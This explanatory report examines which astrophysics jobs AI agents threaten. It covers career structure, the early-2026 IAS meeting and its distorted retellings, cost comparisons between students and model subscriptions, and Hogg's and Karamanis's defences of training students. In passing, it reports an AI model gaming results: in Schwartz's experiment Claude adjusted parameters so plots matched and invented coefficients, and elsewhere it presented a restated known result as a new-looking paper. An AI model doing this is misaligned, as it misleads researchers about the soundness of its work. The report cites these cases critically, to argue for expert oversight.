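# Which scientific jobs the Institute for Advanced Study discussion of AI agents put most at risk

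## Who does the work in astrophysics, and what an AI agent can take over

Astrophysics uses physics to study stars, galaxies and the universe as a whole. Most people in the field both measure things in the sky and try to explain them, so "astronomer" and "astrophysicist" have become nearly interchangeable. The profession is small. *Physicists and Astronomers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, puts the number of astronomer jobs in the country at about 1,800 in 2024, though the bureau probably counts many professors separately as university teachers. Astrophysicists have argued more and more openly about which of their jobs AI agents could take since the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton held a closed meeting on the subject in early 2026. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, running code and using files and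 other tools. How much of astrophysics it can take over depends on who does which part of the work and who pays them.

### The career ladder

Doctoral students are the most junior researchers in astrophysics. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Physical sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile* reports 340 American doctorates in astronomy and astrophysics for 2024, with a median of six years from the start of the programme. Few students pay their own way. At the University of Hawaii Institute for Astronomy, according to its *Graduate Assistantships*, some students begin as teaching assistants, marking homework and holding office hours for undergraduates, and move to research assistantships after a year. Others do research from the start. The research money usually comes from a NASA or National Science Foundation grant to an individual professor.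 An appointment covers up to 20 hours a week and generally runs for one academic year, and renewal depends on the student's performance and the money available. The work may be observing, processing raw data or building instruments, and it is almost always the student's own thesis research too, so the hours worked on the professor's grant are also part of the student's education.

A postdoc is a research post taken after the doctorate, on a fixed-term contract of two or three years. Mulvey and Pold (2023) found in *New Astronomy PhDs* that about two-thirds of new US astronomy PhDs from the classes of 2018 to 2020 took one. Median pay for postdocs at universities was $62,500, compared with $120,000 for classmates who went straight to a long-term job in the private sector. Many postdocs work on a professor's project and are paid from that professor's grant. Others win a fellowship and choose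 their own project. The best-known American scheme, the NASA Hubble Fellowship Program, will offer 24 people up to three years of salary for independent research if NASA's budget permits, according to the Space Telescope Science Institute's *NHFP Class of 2027 Announcement of Opportunity*. Both kinds of postdoc spend much of the day programming and solving technical problems. Postdocs have also become more common. In the American Astronomical Society's 2019 workforce survey of its US members, 81% of PhDs who were still working had held a postdoc, compared with 55% of those who had retired.

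Career paths divide after the postdoc. Staff scientists work at observatories, space agencies and laboratories, where they calibrate instruments, maintain archives and help outside users, with some time left for their own research. Research software engineers write, test and maintain the code that other people's research depends on. Staff jobs like these do not always require a doctorate or postdoc. A careers brochure from the AAS says that software developers and telescope operators typically need only a bachelor's or master's degree.

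The security of these staff posts depends on where the salary comes from. *Ground-Based Astronomical Instrumentation Development in the United States* (2021) compares the groups that build telescope instruments. Carnegie Observatories pays its staff from an endowment, so their posts survive the end of a project. The groups at Johns Hopkins and Penn State depend entirely on "soft money", project funding that runs out and has to be won again. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Current employment* gives 2022 survey figures for software engineers across all the sciences. Roughly seven in ten German respondents were on fixed-term contracts, compared with fewer than four in ten in the much smaller Dutch group. In astrophysics, *Windows on the Universe* (2024) warns that short contracts make it hard for universities to compete with industry for good engineers, and calls for a recognised career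 path, which does not yet exist.

Tenured professors are at the top, with permanent appointments that a university can end only for serious cause or in exceptional circumstances. The university pays their salaries whatever happens to their grants. In 2019, 54% of the AAS's US members with PhDs, excluding current postdocs, worked at universities and colleges. Just over half of those had tenure, or a little over a quarter of the whole group. Another 22% of the group described their jobs as temporary. Professors teach, sit on committees, apply for money, hand out tasks and read drafts.

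### One project, from question to paper

Suppose a group wants to know the age of a star cluster. The question usually comes from the professor or a postdoc with some independence. A doctoral student then searches the literature to find out who has measured this cluster before, and how.

Next the student needs data, which already exist for this project. The European satellite Gaia has charted the positions, motions and brightness of stars across the whole sky, and anyone can download the catalogue. Without existing data, the student and supervisor would write a proposal for telescope time, wait for a committee to rank it, and then wait for the observations.

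The next part takes the longest. The student writes a script that picks out the stars moving together across the sky, discards bad measurements, and converts the satellite's data into true brightness and temperature. Stars in a cluster formed at about the same time, and the hottest and most massive burn out first, so the student can estimate the cluster's age from the hottest stars that are still shining normally. To do this, the student compares the measured stars with computer models of clusters of many ages and finds the range of ages that fits.

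The student also checks the work, and a postdoc or the supervisor looks over the results. One common test is to run the script on a simulated cluster of known age and see whether it returns that age. The student writes the first draft and the co-authors mark it up. A journal editor then sends the paper to one or more outside astronomers, usually unpaid, who recommend changes or rejection.

A project takes months, often longer. Senior people generally choose the question and vouch for the answer, while junior people do the work in between.

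Astronomers have begun handing parts of their work to AI agents. In *The Last Astronomers*, a feature for the journal *Science*, Sokol (2026) lists searching the literature, writing code and telescope proposals, doing a first read of other people's proposals, and sometimes solving the scientific problem itself. Alyssa Goodman of the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried for years to separate the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in her data. She gave the problem to ChatGPT, which solved it in a few minutes.

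### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and responds with text or code. In a plain chatbot, the user has to run any script the model writes and report errors back to it. An agent is the same kind of model inside a program that can run the scripts and return the results to the model until the job is finished. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a company's account of a technology it sells, similarly defines an agent as an LLM-based system with a goal and the tools to pursue it.

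Suppose a user asks an agent to estimate the cluster's age from the Gaia file. The model first writes a plan: load the file, select the member stars, fit the age, plot the result. It then writes a script for the first steps, and the surrounding program runs it. The script crashes, and the program sends the error message back to the model as new text. The message shows that the arithmetic failed because some stars have no colour measurement. The model rewrites the script to skip those stars, and the program runs it again and gets a list of members. The next round starts from that list. A project may need dozens of rounds, and the user doesn't need to be present for any of them.

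Google DeepMind argues that agents are good at coding because there is an enormous amount of code to train on and because a computer can usually check whether code is correct. The second reason is weaker in science. For example, dust between a star cluster and the Earth makes the stars look fainter and redder than they are. A script that doesn't correct for dust makes the cluster look too old, but it runs without an error message, so the agent won't fix it unless the model or a person identifies the missing correction.

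Sokol reports a worse case from Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group at the Center for Astrophysics. She asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Both failed, but Claude still produced an entire, impressive-looking paper. Garraffo realised only when she read it that it restated known ideas in a convoluted way. This happened in the first half of 2026, and stronger models will fail like this less often, but it took someone who knew the subject to notice the problem.

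### Why astrophysics is so exposed

David Hogg, a computational astrophysicist at New York University, says AI agents are affecting his field early because LLMs can now do data science, and a large and growing share of astrophysics is data science. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, Hogg (2026) gives the Gaia satellite as the extreme case. A European military contractor built and launched it, a professional consortium processes its measurements, and most astronomers just use the finished catalogue. Hogg suggests that a data scientist who has taken one astronomy class might be better prepared for that kind of work than an astronomer who has taken one data science class.

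Astronomical data are also unusually easy for a machine to access. Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, traces this to decades of deliberate effort. In 1982 the International Astronomical Union urged everyone to adopt a single file format, which is still the standard, and funders then pushed for public archives and free software. Every year since 2003, more than half of the papers based on Hubble Space Telescope data have used archival data. The data raise no privacy problems and have almost no commercial value, so there is little reason to restrict access. Astronomers also adopted AI tools early. In a 2024 AAS survey that Offner cites, 48% of nearly 500 respondents had used AI to program.

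An astrophysicist working from an archive can get from question to finished paper without leaving the computer, so an AI agent may be able to as well. The cluster project, for example, has no laboratory testing stage. In biology, an agent can propose a drug target in an afternoon, but someone then has to grow cells to test it, which can't be rushed. Google DeepMind calls this testing stage the new bottleneck in science.

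I would not read that as a pure advantage for the agents' users, because the bench also catches mistakes.

Hogg points out that in a science without applications, a wrong result can persist and lead to further wrong results. A wrong age for a star cluster has no practical consequences that would expose it, whereas a drug based on a false result fails in the clinic. Astronomers mostly catch errors by inspecting each other's data and code, which takes people and time. Hogg estimates that an LLM works about 100,000 times faster than a capable human team, taking minutes instead of months. Some of the effects are already visible at journals. Ethan Vishniac, who edits the AAS journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since LLMs became popular and that reviewers have become harder to find.

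People still have to build spectrographs and cameras and keep observatories running. Even a student at a small university telescope judges the weather, decides whether the data are good enough and rearranges the night's schedule on the spot. Offner says that checking telescope data for problems caused by weather and faulty instruments still relies heavily on human experts. She doubts that this can last, because one planned detector upgrade alone will make datasets 75 times larger. Hands-on work also protects fewer people than outsiders might expect, since astronomers typically visit an observatory only a few times a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

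### A task is not a job

A job is a set of tasks, such as fitting a model to data, that someone is paid to do. The bureau lists eight typical duties for physicists and astronomers: developing theories, planning and conducting studies, applying for funds, doing calculations, designing equipment, writing software, writing papers and giving talks. Agents can already do much of the calculating, programming and drafting, but that doesn't mean three-eighths of the jobs will disappear.

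Technology has taken over work in astronomy before. In the nineteenth century, photography replaced looking through the eyepiece, but astronomers kept their jobs. The photographs also created new jobs. Harvard accumulated some 600,000 glass plates and brought in women, known as "computers", to measure them. Sokol describes a 1934 plate on which one of them, Muriel Mussells Seyfert, marked 431 galaxies in a single cluster by hand. Electronic machines later took over the calculating, and "computer" stopped being a job for a person. Unlike the astronomers, who had many other tasks, the human computers had mostly done the kind of work that the machines could do.

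This reasoning could go either way for research software engineers. The Research Software Alliance's *Research Software Engineers in the Age of GenAI* (2026) expects the role to change and keep its value, because researchers who let agents write complicated programs lose touch with their own code and will need experts to oversee it. The alliance speaks for the profession, so its conclusion is unsurprising, but the mechanism is plausible. It leaves open how many posts there will be. If one engineer with agents can do the work of three, an institute may get three times as much software, or it may employ one engineer instead of three, cutting two jobs even though none has been fully automated.

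The distinction works differently for doctoral students, because their job is partly to practise. Hogg compares the claim that an LLM does something "better than a graduate student" with the claim that a calculator beats a twelve-year-old at long division. Nobody minds the calculator doing long division once the child understands the idea. But Hogg thinks PhD students should be writing code, reading papers and plotting results. If an agent takes over those tasks, a student can keep the post but lose much of the training it is meant to provide.

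How soon this affects someone's job depends on their contract. A professor who concludes that agents can do a research assistant's work can end the position when the grant or yearly appointment comes up for renewal. For a postdoc, the wait is two or three years at most. A university that reached the same conclusion about a tenured professor's calculations would ordinarily have to wait for the professor to retire.

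## What was said about jobs at the IAS meeting

The Institute for Advanced Study is a private research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, whose professors have no classes to teach. David Kipping, a Columbia University astronomer who studies planets around other stars, spent a week there in late January 2026. One meeting "shook me so much", he wrote afterwards, that he recorded a podcast episode about it without his usual guest. Play Podcasts lists the 74-minute *Cool Worlds Podcast* episode, "We Need To Talk About AI", under 1 February.

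Almost everything the public knows about the meeting comes from those 74 minutes. The fullest written account of them is *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, an essay on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own articles. The essayist has strong views about AI and doesn't always mark where Kipping's views end. The essay's last line also dates the meeting to 2025, a year too early. SmarterX, whose founder, Paul Roetzer, also runs the Marketing AI Institute, published a shorter account, *The World's Smartest People Acknowledge AI Can Do What They Do*. The two accounts give the same main figure but sometimes attribute statements to different people.

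### The room and the talk

The day after giving an astronomy colloquium in Princeton, Kipping stopped by the institute and walked into a closed meeting about what AI was doing to science. A senior astrophysics professor, whom Kipping deliberately does not name, had convened it. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, about thirty people were there, including developers of Enzo, Gadget and Illustris, galaxy formation simulations with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A historian on a video link told them that this was a historic moment and that someone should document it, and the room laughed. The lead professor presented for about forty minutes, and an open discussion followed.

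The professor began with programming, saying that AI now writes code an order of magnitude better than people do. SmarterX uses the phrase "complete coding supremacy" and calls it the consensus of the room. In the DEV Community essay, the professor makes the claim and nobody raises a hand to disagree. That is weaker than a consensus, because someone who thought AI was excellent at short scripts but unreliable on a big simulation could have sat through the talk without objecting.

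"An order of magnitude" means roughly ten times, but neither account makes clear what the professor was comparing. An agent that writes code ten times faster than a person saves the hours spent typing, but the code still has to be tested. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes would also save much of the testing, so it would be a far greater threat to someone whose job is to test and maintain code.

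He then said he had given AI agents control of his email, files, servers and calendar. He mainly used Claude and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, with GPT as a backup. Roughly a third of the room raised their hands to say they had also given agents this much control. The show of hands is the closest thing to a measurement reported from the meeting. It suggests that about ten people had done so and about twenty had not, even among researchers who had chosen to attend a meeting on AI.

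The essayist's habits changed as he came to trust the models. He says he started with Cursor because it shows the user every change to the code. Later he found this more annoying than helpful and moved to Claude, which splits a task among several sub-agents and doesn't show every change. To check an answer, he would solve the problem in Cursor, ask Claude to review the solution, and discuss the result with GPT.

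This checking routine also affects jobs, because two more language models did part of the work that would otherwise fall to a postdoc or supervisor. The essayist worries that the models could share a mistake because they were trained on similar material. For example, all three might fail to correct a star cluster's brightness for dust and so produce the same wrong age.

Job losses came up directly in the discussion of ethics. The lead professor acknowledged the usual objections to AI, including lost jobs, energy use, climate damage and the power it gives billionaires, but said he didn't care because the advantage was too great. Kipping summed up the mood as "ethics be damned". There is no report of the professor saying which jobs would be lost.

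He also wanted to persuade his colleagues to persist with agents. He told them that he had spent enormous amounts of time on trial and error, some of it shouting at the models in capital letters, and that most people try an agent once, get rubbish and give up. His wish to persuade them gave him a strong reason to describe the tools at their best.

### Ninety percent of one professor's work

The most quoted claim from the meeting is the lead professor's estimate that AI could do about 90% of his intellectual work, though he added that the figure might be 60% or 99%. He meant analytical reasoning, mathematics and problem-solving as well as code.

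If the AI does 60% of the work, he still has two-fifths of it to do, compared with a tenth at 90% and a hundredth at 99%. If the AI's share took none of his time, he could get through two and a half, ten or a hundred times as much work as before. But he has to set the tasks and check the results. If that takes a tenth as long as doing the AI's share himself, the multiples drop to about two, five and nine. At 99%, he would spend nine-tenths of his working time on supervision, so the number of people a group needs depends heavily on how much checking the models require.

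The professor was also describing what AI could do for him in particular. He has decades of experience in choosing problems and recognising wrong answers, and by his own account he had spent many hours learning to use the tools. A first-year doctoral student with the same subscription would lack both advantages. AI could quite possibly do 90% or more of the student's tasks too, but the student would be less able to tell when it had done them badly.

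The 90% figure was an estimate given in a talk, with a very wide margin. Neither account lists the tasks behind it or records his working hours.

The one worked example in *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* is Kipping's own. He had an integral that Mathematica, a standard program for symbolic mathematics, could not solve. ChatGPT 5.2 solved it and wrote out the substitutions step by step, and a numerical check confirmed the answer. This is good evidence that a model available in January 2026 could do mathematics that an astrophysicist needed. It is also a favourable case, since a computer can check an integral by adding up the area under the curve. Much of a professor's work has no such test, including judging whether a research question was worth two years of a student's time.

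### How the number changed in retelling

The claim began to shift within the DEV Community essay itself, from one man's estimate of what is possible to a description of how science gets done. The essayist first reports that AI *can* perform 90% of the professor's work. A few paragraphs later, the essayist writes that "a model performs ninety percent of his thinking", and towards the end asks what happens if models produce 90% of the work in science generally.

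SmarterX applied the figure to the right person, writing that AI models could already do roughly 90% of what the lead faculty member could do, but it left out the figures of 60 and 99. It also called the gathering an "emergency meeting", which doesn't fit well with a forty-minute talk encouraging colleagues to adopt the tools. Roetzer said that the smartest people imaginable "are worried about this". Kipping was certainly worried, but the professor who convened the meeting had just told everyone that the benefits outweighed his concerns.

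By 5 February, the 90% figure had been applied to another industry. crypto.jobs' *Leading Researchers Report AI Tools Handle 90% of Intellectual Work* (2026) opens by saying that AI agents "now perform up to 90%" of leading scientists' intellectual workload. This replaces one professor with a group of scientists, "can do" with "now perform", and the professor's middle estimate with a maximum. The article then applies the claim to people who build software for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, although nobody at the meeting is reported to have mentioned them.

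BitDegree's *AI Takes Over Research Tasks, Scientists Voice New Fears* attributes more to the group as a whole. In its summary, those present agreed that scientists now widely rely on AI for work they used to do themselves, and they worried about losing skills and about breakthroughs that humans might not understand. In the DEV Community essay, the worry about breakthroughs is Kipping's own. He imagines an AI designing a fusion reactor that no human can understand, and says he doesn't know whether he would want to live in such a world. BitDegree's summary would lead a reader to think he had heard this worry from others at the meeting.

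A similar thing happened to a different story in June. ThePrint's *Astrophysicists are asking if AI will take away their jobs* (2026) can be mistaken for coverage of the Princeton meeting, but it summarises Sokol's feature in *Science* and mentions neither Kipping nor the institute. Sokol had reported that the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guessed AI might rival postdocs after another year of progress. In ThePrint, Schwartz claims that he could teach Claude to reach that level within a year. Sokol also warned that AI could take opportunities away from junior scientists in astrophysics, and ThePrint extends this warning to every field of research.

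All of these changes make the claim broader or firmer, but less useful for working out who might lose a job, because they leave out the person, the tasks and the margin of error.

### Who is most exposed

Kipping's account puts young scientists at the greatest risk and tenured professors at the least. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* doesn't attribute either end of this ranking to anyone in the room. The ranking most likely comes from Kipping's own reflection in the podcast rather than from the meeting, since he is the only person quoted in that part of the essay. The table shows what the essay says about each group, including some that Kipping discussed without ranking them.

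| Group | Exposure | Reason | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | Highest | A subscription costs far less than a student, and federal grants are shrinking | Probably Kipping, who voiced the case against training students without endorsing it |
| Postdocs | High, as young scientists | No separate argument, except that the best tools are expensive for them | No speaker identified |
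| Researchers known for technical brilliance | Losing their advantage | AI can now do much of the coding and mathematics | Rests on the lead professor's claims; no speaker identified for the conclusion |
| Co-authors recruited for a single skill | Losing invitations | An agent can do the calculation instead | Kipping |
| Tenured professors | Lowest | A university can hardly dismiss them | Probably Kipping |

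The case against students is the harshest, and Kipping presented it cautiously, saying, "I'm not endorsing this, but I can imagine someone saying it." The imagined person asks why anyone should spend five years training a scientist if there may be no scientists, in the familiar sense, by the end. That question depends on a forecast about the whole profession, but a professor could act on the cost comparison at the next grant renewal without one.

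Postdocs barely came up in the discussion. The lead professor was paying hundreds of dollars a month for AI out of his own pocket, which a graduate student or young postdoc may not be able to afford. That would put junior people at a disadvantage when competing for jobs against others with better tools, even if AI never replaced any of them. A department could solve this by paying for the subscriptions, but a shortage of posts would be harder for it to fix.

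The ranking also doesn't follow from the 90% claim. The only person at the meeting who estimated how much of his work AI could do was a senior professor, yet the ranking lists senior professors as the safest. If exposure depended only on what AI can do, he would be among the most at risk. His contract protects him, although the essayist overstates how much by saying that a university would have to dissolve itself to get rid of tenured staff.

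Physics has traditionally rewarded people who could solve differential equations in their heads or write a complex simulation. According to the essay, these skills now matter much less, and the people who do well are those who can break a problem into pieces a model can handle, stay patient when it repeatedly makes things up, and build a reliable routine out of prompts and agents. The essay compares this to management. Professors who have run a research group have years of practice at dividing up work and dealing with flawed drafts, so the change may give them a second advantage. A patient second-year student could also learn to work this way, though, and may have fewer old habits to drop.

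Within a few minutes, AI came up both as a reason to doubt the value of training students and as a factor in admitting them. The lead professor already used AI to help screen graduate applicants, and a question came up about what to select for if coding and mathematical fluency might be worth little in five years. Kipping said he would probably not work with a student who refused on principle to use AI, which he compared to refusing to use the internet.

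People at the lunch did not rank jobs by risk. They talked about money, particularly how investors in AI companies would recover their investment. In one scenario, the companies keep prices low until scientists depend on the models and have lost the skills to work without them, then charge thousands of dollars a month. A department that had stopped taking students in the meantime would be in a weak position, because replacing them takes about six years. In another scenario, the companies demand a share of the patents from research done with their models, perhaps 10% or as much as half. This would matter much more to chemists and engineers, because astrophysics produces few patents.

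The essay doesn't mention research software engineers, although the professor's opening claim was about code and some of the people listening had written famous programs. It also leaves out staff scientists, instrument builders, telescope operators and assistant professors who are still working towards tenure. These assistant professors do the same job as the safest group, but their contracts end if the university denies them tenure.

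SmarterX drops the ranking and comes close to reversing it. It ends its article by telling copywriters, salespeople, human resources staff and professors that AI will overtake them, if it hasn't already. A professor may well be overtaken, but by Kipping's account will probably still have a salary the following year.

### How far to trust the account

Sokol is the only independent source for the meeting itself. He reports that major institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study and the Space Telescope Science Institute, "have rushed to hold meetings" on language models and AI agents in science. His report makes it very unlikely that Kipping misunderstood what the meeting was about, but it doesn't confirm the 90%, the show of hands or anything else people said there.

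Kipping is well placed to report on the meeting. He has worked with machine learning in astronomy for about a decade, though he stopped building his own models eight years ago because the field was moving too fast to follow. He uses AI to proofread papers, fix code and search the literature, but doesn't consider himself a power user. He spoke under his own name within days of the meeting, and about thirty people could have corrected him. He also has a YouTube channel with a million and a half subscribers, though, and they are more likely to listen to a story about a shocking meeting than a dull one.

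Kipping's shock may have affected what he noticed. In the essayist's retelling, the claims surprised him less than finding that a whole room agreed with worries he had thought were his alone. Someone having that experience will tend to remember the agreement, and could easily miss a person who shrugged or who quietly told a neighbour they disagreed.

Silence is hard to interpret in a meeting like this. No cameras were running, which probably made the senior people franker, and a professor with a permanent post risks little by announcing that AI can do most of his thinking. A postdoc who said the same would be giving a reason not to renew their contract, and one who disagreed with the professor might be contradicting a future referee. The essay doesn't record how many junior people attended and attributes no remarks to them, although they came out as the most exposed group.

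The audience was also unrepresentative of the field. People who write simulation codes spend their careers on the kind of work AI agents do best, and those who came were interested enough in AI to spend part of a day on it. Astronomers who build detectors might have given the professor a lower number. Even Cecilia Garraffo of AstroAI, who is hardly a sceptic, told Sokol in the spring that AI had not yet surpassed human abilities, a view she had reached after her failed black hole test.

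Because Kipping won't name the lead professor, outsiders can't ask him which tasks he had in mind or whether he still believes the figure. He may well have raised it since, as the models have improved much over the year. Other institutions have been just as reluctant to discuss this in public. When Sokol asked to visit the Flatiron Institute, a privately funded research centre in New York where many astrophysicists work, a member of its communications team turned him down after weeks of emails, saying the internal politics around AI had become too fraught.

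The low ranking of young scientists has better support than the 90% figure, because people who weren't in Princeton reached it independently. Ethan Vishniac, the journal editor, called their situation "nightmarish", citing sharp cuts to American science budgets and threats to foreign students' visas as well as AI. Kipping's account also mentions the grant cuts. If a professor takes on fewer students next year, it will be difficult, perhaps even for the professor, to tell how much of that is due to AI and how much to a smaller grant.

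The argument that AI makes students unnecessary predates this meeting. In September 2025, four months earlier, a guest speaker in the physics department at New York University left an AI agent called Denario running on the screen behind him while he talked. It searched journals, came up with ideas and produced whole papers, some plausible and some obviously silly. According to Sokol, the speaker then told his audience, most of whom were graduate students, that with tools like this they no longer needed graduate students.

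## Doctoral students: the comparison of costs and the replies to it

The speaker at New York University argued from speed, while the argument Kipping imagined someone making is about money. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, training a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year, counting salary, health insurance and tuition, while a subscription to a model costs $20 a month. Kipping did not endorse the argument in February, and by April he was warning against it. In StationLM's *Searching for Alien Life, the UFO Disclosure Era, the Great Filter* (2026), a machine transcript of his interview on the actor and neuroscientist Mayim Bialik's podcast, he gives the same figures and says the greatest danger of AI in science is probably to the training of junior scientists, because senior people will be tempted to "skip to the 20 bucks a month answer".

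### Working the sum

At $20 a month, the model costs $240 a year, so the student costs about 417 times as much. But the lead professor reportedly pays hundreds of dollars a month for his AI tools. At $300 a month, they would cost $3,600 a year, and the student would cost about 28 times as much.

Someone also has to supervise the model. In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude through a theoretical physics paper as he would have guided a second-year student. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that he spent more than 50 hours on oversight. If an hour of a professor's time costs the university $150 (a round number, for illustration), that adds more than $7,500. But students need supervision too. A one-hour meeting every week takes about 50 hours a year, before the professor has read any drafts, so the comparison should add about $7,500 to the cost of a student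 as well.

| What the sum includes | Student, per year | Model, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $20 monthly subscription | $100,000 | $240 | 417 to 1 |
| $300 a month in subscriptions | $100,000 | $3,600 | 28 to 1 |
| $300 a month, plus 50 hours of a professor's time on each side | $107,500 | $11,100 | 10 to 1 |

The last row assumes one paper a year from each. A professor could produce more papers with the model, but at Schwartz's rate each would take another 50 hours. Ten papers would take 500 hours, a quarter of a working year, and cost about $79,000, nearly all of it for the professor's time. Schwartz's model is now a year old, and a better one probably needs less supervision, which would raise the ratio again.

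The $100,000 is a rough figure. The essayist doesn't break it down, and stipends and tuition vary a lot between universities. The list also leaves out overhead, the percentage that a university adds to a grant to pay for buildings and administration. The model is still much cheaper if the true cost is $60,000, which would lower the last ratio to about 6 to 1. A true cost of $150,000 would raise it to about 14 to 1.

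Who pays the student matters more. The comparison is most dangerous for a research assistant paid from a professor's grant, since a student with an outside fellowship may cost the grant nothing and a teaching assistant earns the money by teaching. At $100,000 a year, supporting a research assistant through a typical six-year doctorate costs $600,000, whereas the professor can cancel an AI subscription at the end of the month.

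### What the student is for

All of this assumes that a professor takes on a student to get results. Minas Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects that assumption in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026). Karamanis imagines a new assistant professor who gives a first-year student a project that will take the student about a year, though the professor could finish it alone in a month or two. At $150 an hour, the professor's time would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, so the student was a poor bargain long before Claude was available. Karamanis's explanation is that the professor's real aim is to train a scientist, and the project is only a means of doing so.

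That is a little too generous to professors. They rarely have two free months, and a professor with four students can run four projects at once. Students also get faster later in the doctorate. Most professors probably want both to get results and to train scientists, and until recently they couldn't get the results without paying for the training.

### Hogg's reply

David Hogg wrote *Why do we do astrophysics?* after meeting Matthew Daunt, a doctoral student who had just come from the NYU talk. "He was like, 'I'm not cattle,'" Hogg told Sokol.

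Hogg defends students while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the models will become as good at data science as people are. The progress models have made since February, when he thought they produced only slop, therefore doesn't weaken his case.

Hogg begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that people are always ends and never merely means. In a research group, this means that a professor should give a student work only if the student will benefit from doing it. Grant proposals commonly ask for money to pay students and promise results from those students in return, and Hogg suspects that this arrangement might be unethical.

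Hogg then considers whether the science could matter more than the student. In medicine it might, because patients are waiting for the results. He says a science has "clinical value" only if some practical use depends on its results being right. Astrophysics fails this test, because nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He makes one exception, for the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. He concludes that in the rest of the field, short-term results matter less than the people producing them.

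Hogg next claims that astrophysicists don't do astrophysics to find out the answers, and he expects this claim to draw the most disagreement. He argues that anyone who can get a PhD in the subject could earn enough elsewhere to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers sooner. Jim Simons did something similar with his hedge fund fortune, which has led to more results than any one astrophysicist has produced. Hogg concludes that people who stay in the field want to do the work themselves. People can't learn to do it from books, because becoming an astrophysicist means measuring or predicting something new. If machines take over that work, there will eventually be no astrophysicists.

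Hogg then argues against two extreme policies. Under the one he calls "let-them-cook", models would think up, carry out and write up most projects, and people would read the results. He concedes that this would produce new knowledge and would satisfy the public's love of astronomy almost as well as human research does. He would also love a world in which people and models worked side by side, but he thinks the models' output would make that impossible. A single model has a 100,000-fold advantage in speed, and he estimates that astronomers in the US already control enough computers to run some 10,000 copies. Together these could write papers up to a billion times faster than people can. Researchers are obliged to check and cite work that bears on their own, and they could not keep up with that many papers.

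Hogg considers the objection that there aren't a billion good ideas a year. He answers that the models would then get to most of the available ideas first. This would be especially bad for students, since a thesis has to contain something new.

The opposite policy, "ban-and-punish", would outlaw the models for everything but menial tasks, and students would keep working much as they did in 2019. Hogg objects that astrophysicists would have to spend much of their time policing one another as machine-written work became harder to detect. A ban would also waste money and violate academic freedom, which he thinks students deserve as much as professors do. Astrophysics offers no practical benefits in return for its funding, so Hogg regards the money as a gift that researchers must spend efficiently.

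This last point is hard to reconcile with Hogg's own position, because if researchers owe their funders efficiency, a professor who can get a paper for a tenth of the price seems to have a duty to do so. Hogg acknowledges that efficiency is "slightly in conflict" with treating people as ends. "Slightly" seems too weak, since this conflict is the whole case against hiring students.

The only policy he proposes himself is openness about how researchers use the models. He also passes on a rule of thumb from Adrian Price-Whelan of the Flatiron Institute, which is to treat a model like a colleague who isn't a co-author. A student could ask such a colleague for help speeding up code, but wouldn't ask them to write it.

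### Objections to Hogg

Kant's principle applies to how professors treat the students they have, but not to how many they take. A professor who takes none isn't using anyone as a means, as Hogg partly concedes when he notes that let-them-cook doesn't use people at all. So the principle can't justify keeping student posts without his further claim that astrophysics is only worth having if people do it.

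The hedge fund argument for that claim is weak. Being good at physics doesn't make someone good at business, so most astrophysicists never had the choice that Simons had. Even for those who did, choosing to do the work themselves shows only that they enjoy it, and they may also care a great deal about the answer.

Sokol asked Cecilia Garraffo of AstroAI how she would feel if people no longer made discoveries like those recorded on Harvard's old glass plates. "What I love is to chase the truth," she replied. The work on the plates had plainly been tedious, and she thinks astronomers should use a tool if it reaches the truth faster and better. She called hiding the truth so that people can feel they discovered it "very narcissistic, in a way".

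In practice she and Hogg may not be far apart. Her ideal is a model that can solve very hard equations but leaves people to choose the questions and interpret the answers. Beyond that point, she says, "we have to press the brakes." But even her ideal would be hard on students. Senior people already do most of the choosing and interpreting, and the model would do much of the work in between, where first-year students start.

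People who agree with Hogg are also tempted by the cheaper option. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, Garraffo's deputy, told Sokol that he would find it more rewarding to spend months on a problem with a person than minutes with a brilliant chatbot. But he admitted that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into prompts and get results much faster, and that pressure to be more productive might push him to do so. He hadn't wanted to say this at the group's discussion the day before because students were in the room.

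Hogg also has to explain why the public should pay $100,000 a year for someone's personal development. His best answer is that very few of his PhD students become research astrophysicists. Most people with astrophysics PhDs go into technology, finance, engineering and similar work, and he says that Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics for this reason. On this view, the public is paying to train people, and the papers are a by-product. But a government that wants more engineers could just train engineers. The argument also depends on employers continuing to want people who can build computational models, even though agents can now do much of the programming.

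### Alice and Bob

Karamanis gives a more practical reason for training students. The imaginary professor takes on two, Alice and Bob, and gives them similar projects using public data on galaxies. Alice reads papers with a pencil, gets stuck on the coordinate system and writes a script that produces meaningless plots. Bob uses an AI agent, which summarises the papers, explains the statistics, fixes his code and finally writes his paper. Their weekly meetings with the professor seem much the same, and each publishes one sound paper after minor revisions.

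By the end of the year Alice can write a likelihood function, the formula for how probable the data would be if a given theory were true. She can also sense when something is wrong with a plot. Without the agent, Bob can do no more than he could on his first day.

This becomes a serious problem when Bob has to judge an agent's work for himself. Karamanis points to Schwartz's experiment, in which Claude took three days to write a complete draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match and had invented coefficients. He was suspicious of one logarithmic term because he had worked out similar terms by hand for years. Bob would have missed all of this, and the paper would have been wrong. Karamanis therefore thinks people learn to supervise AI by doing the work that AI is about to take over.

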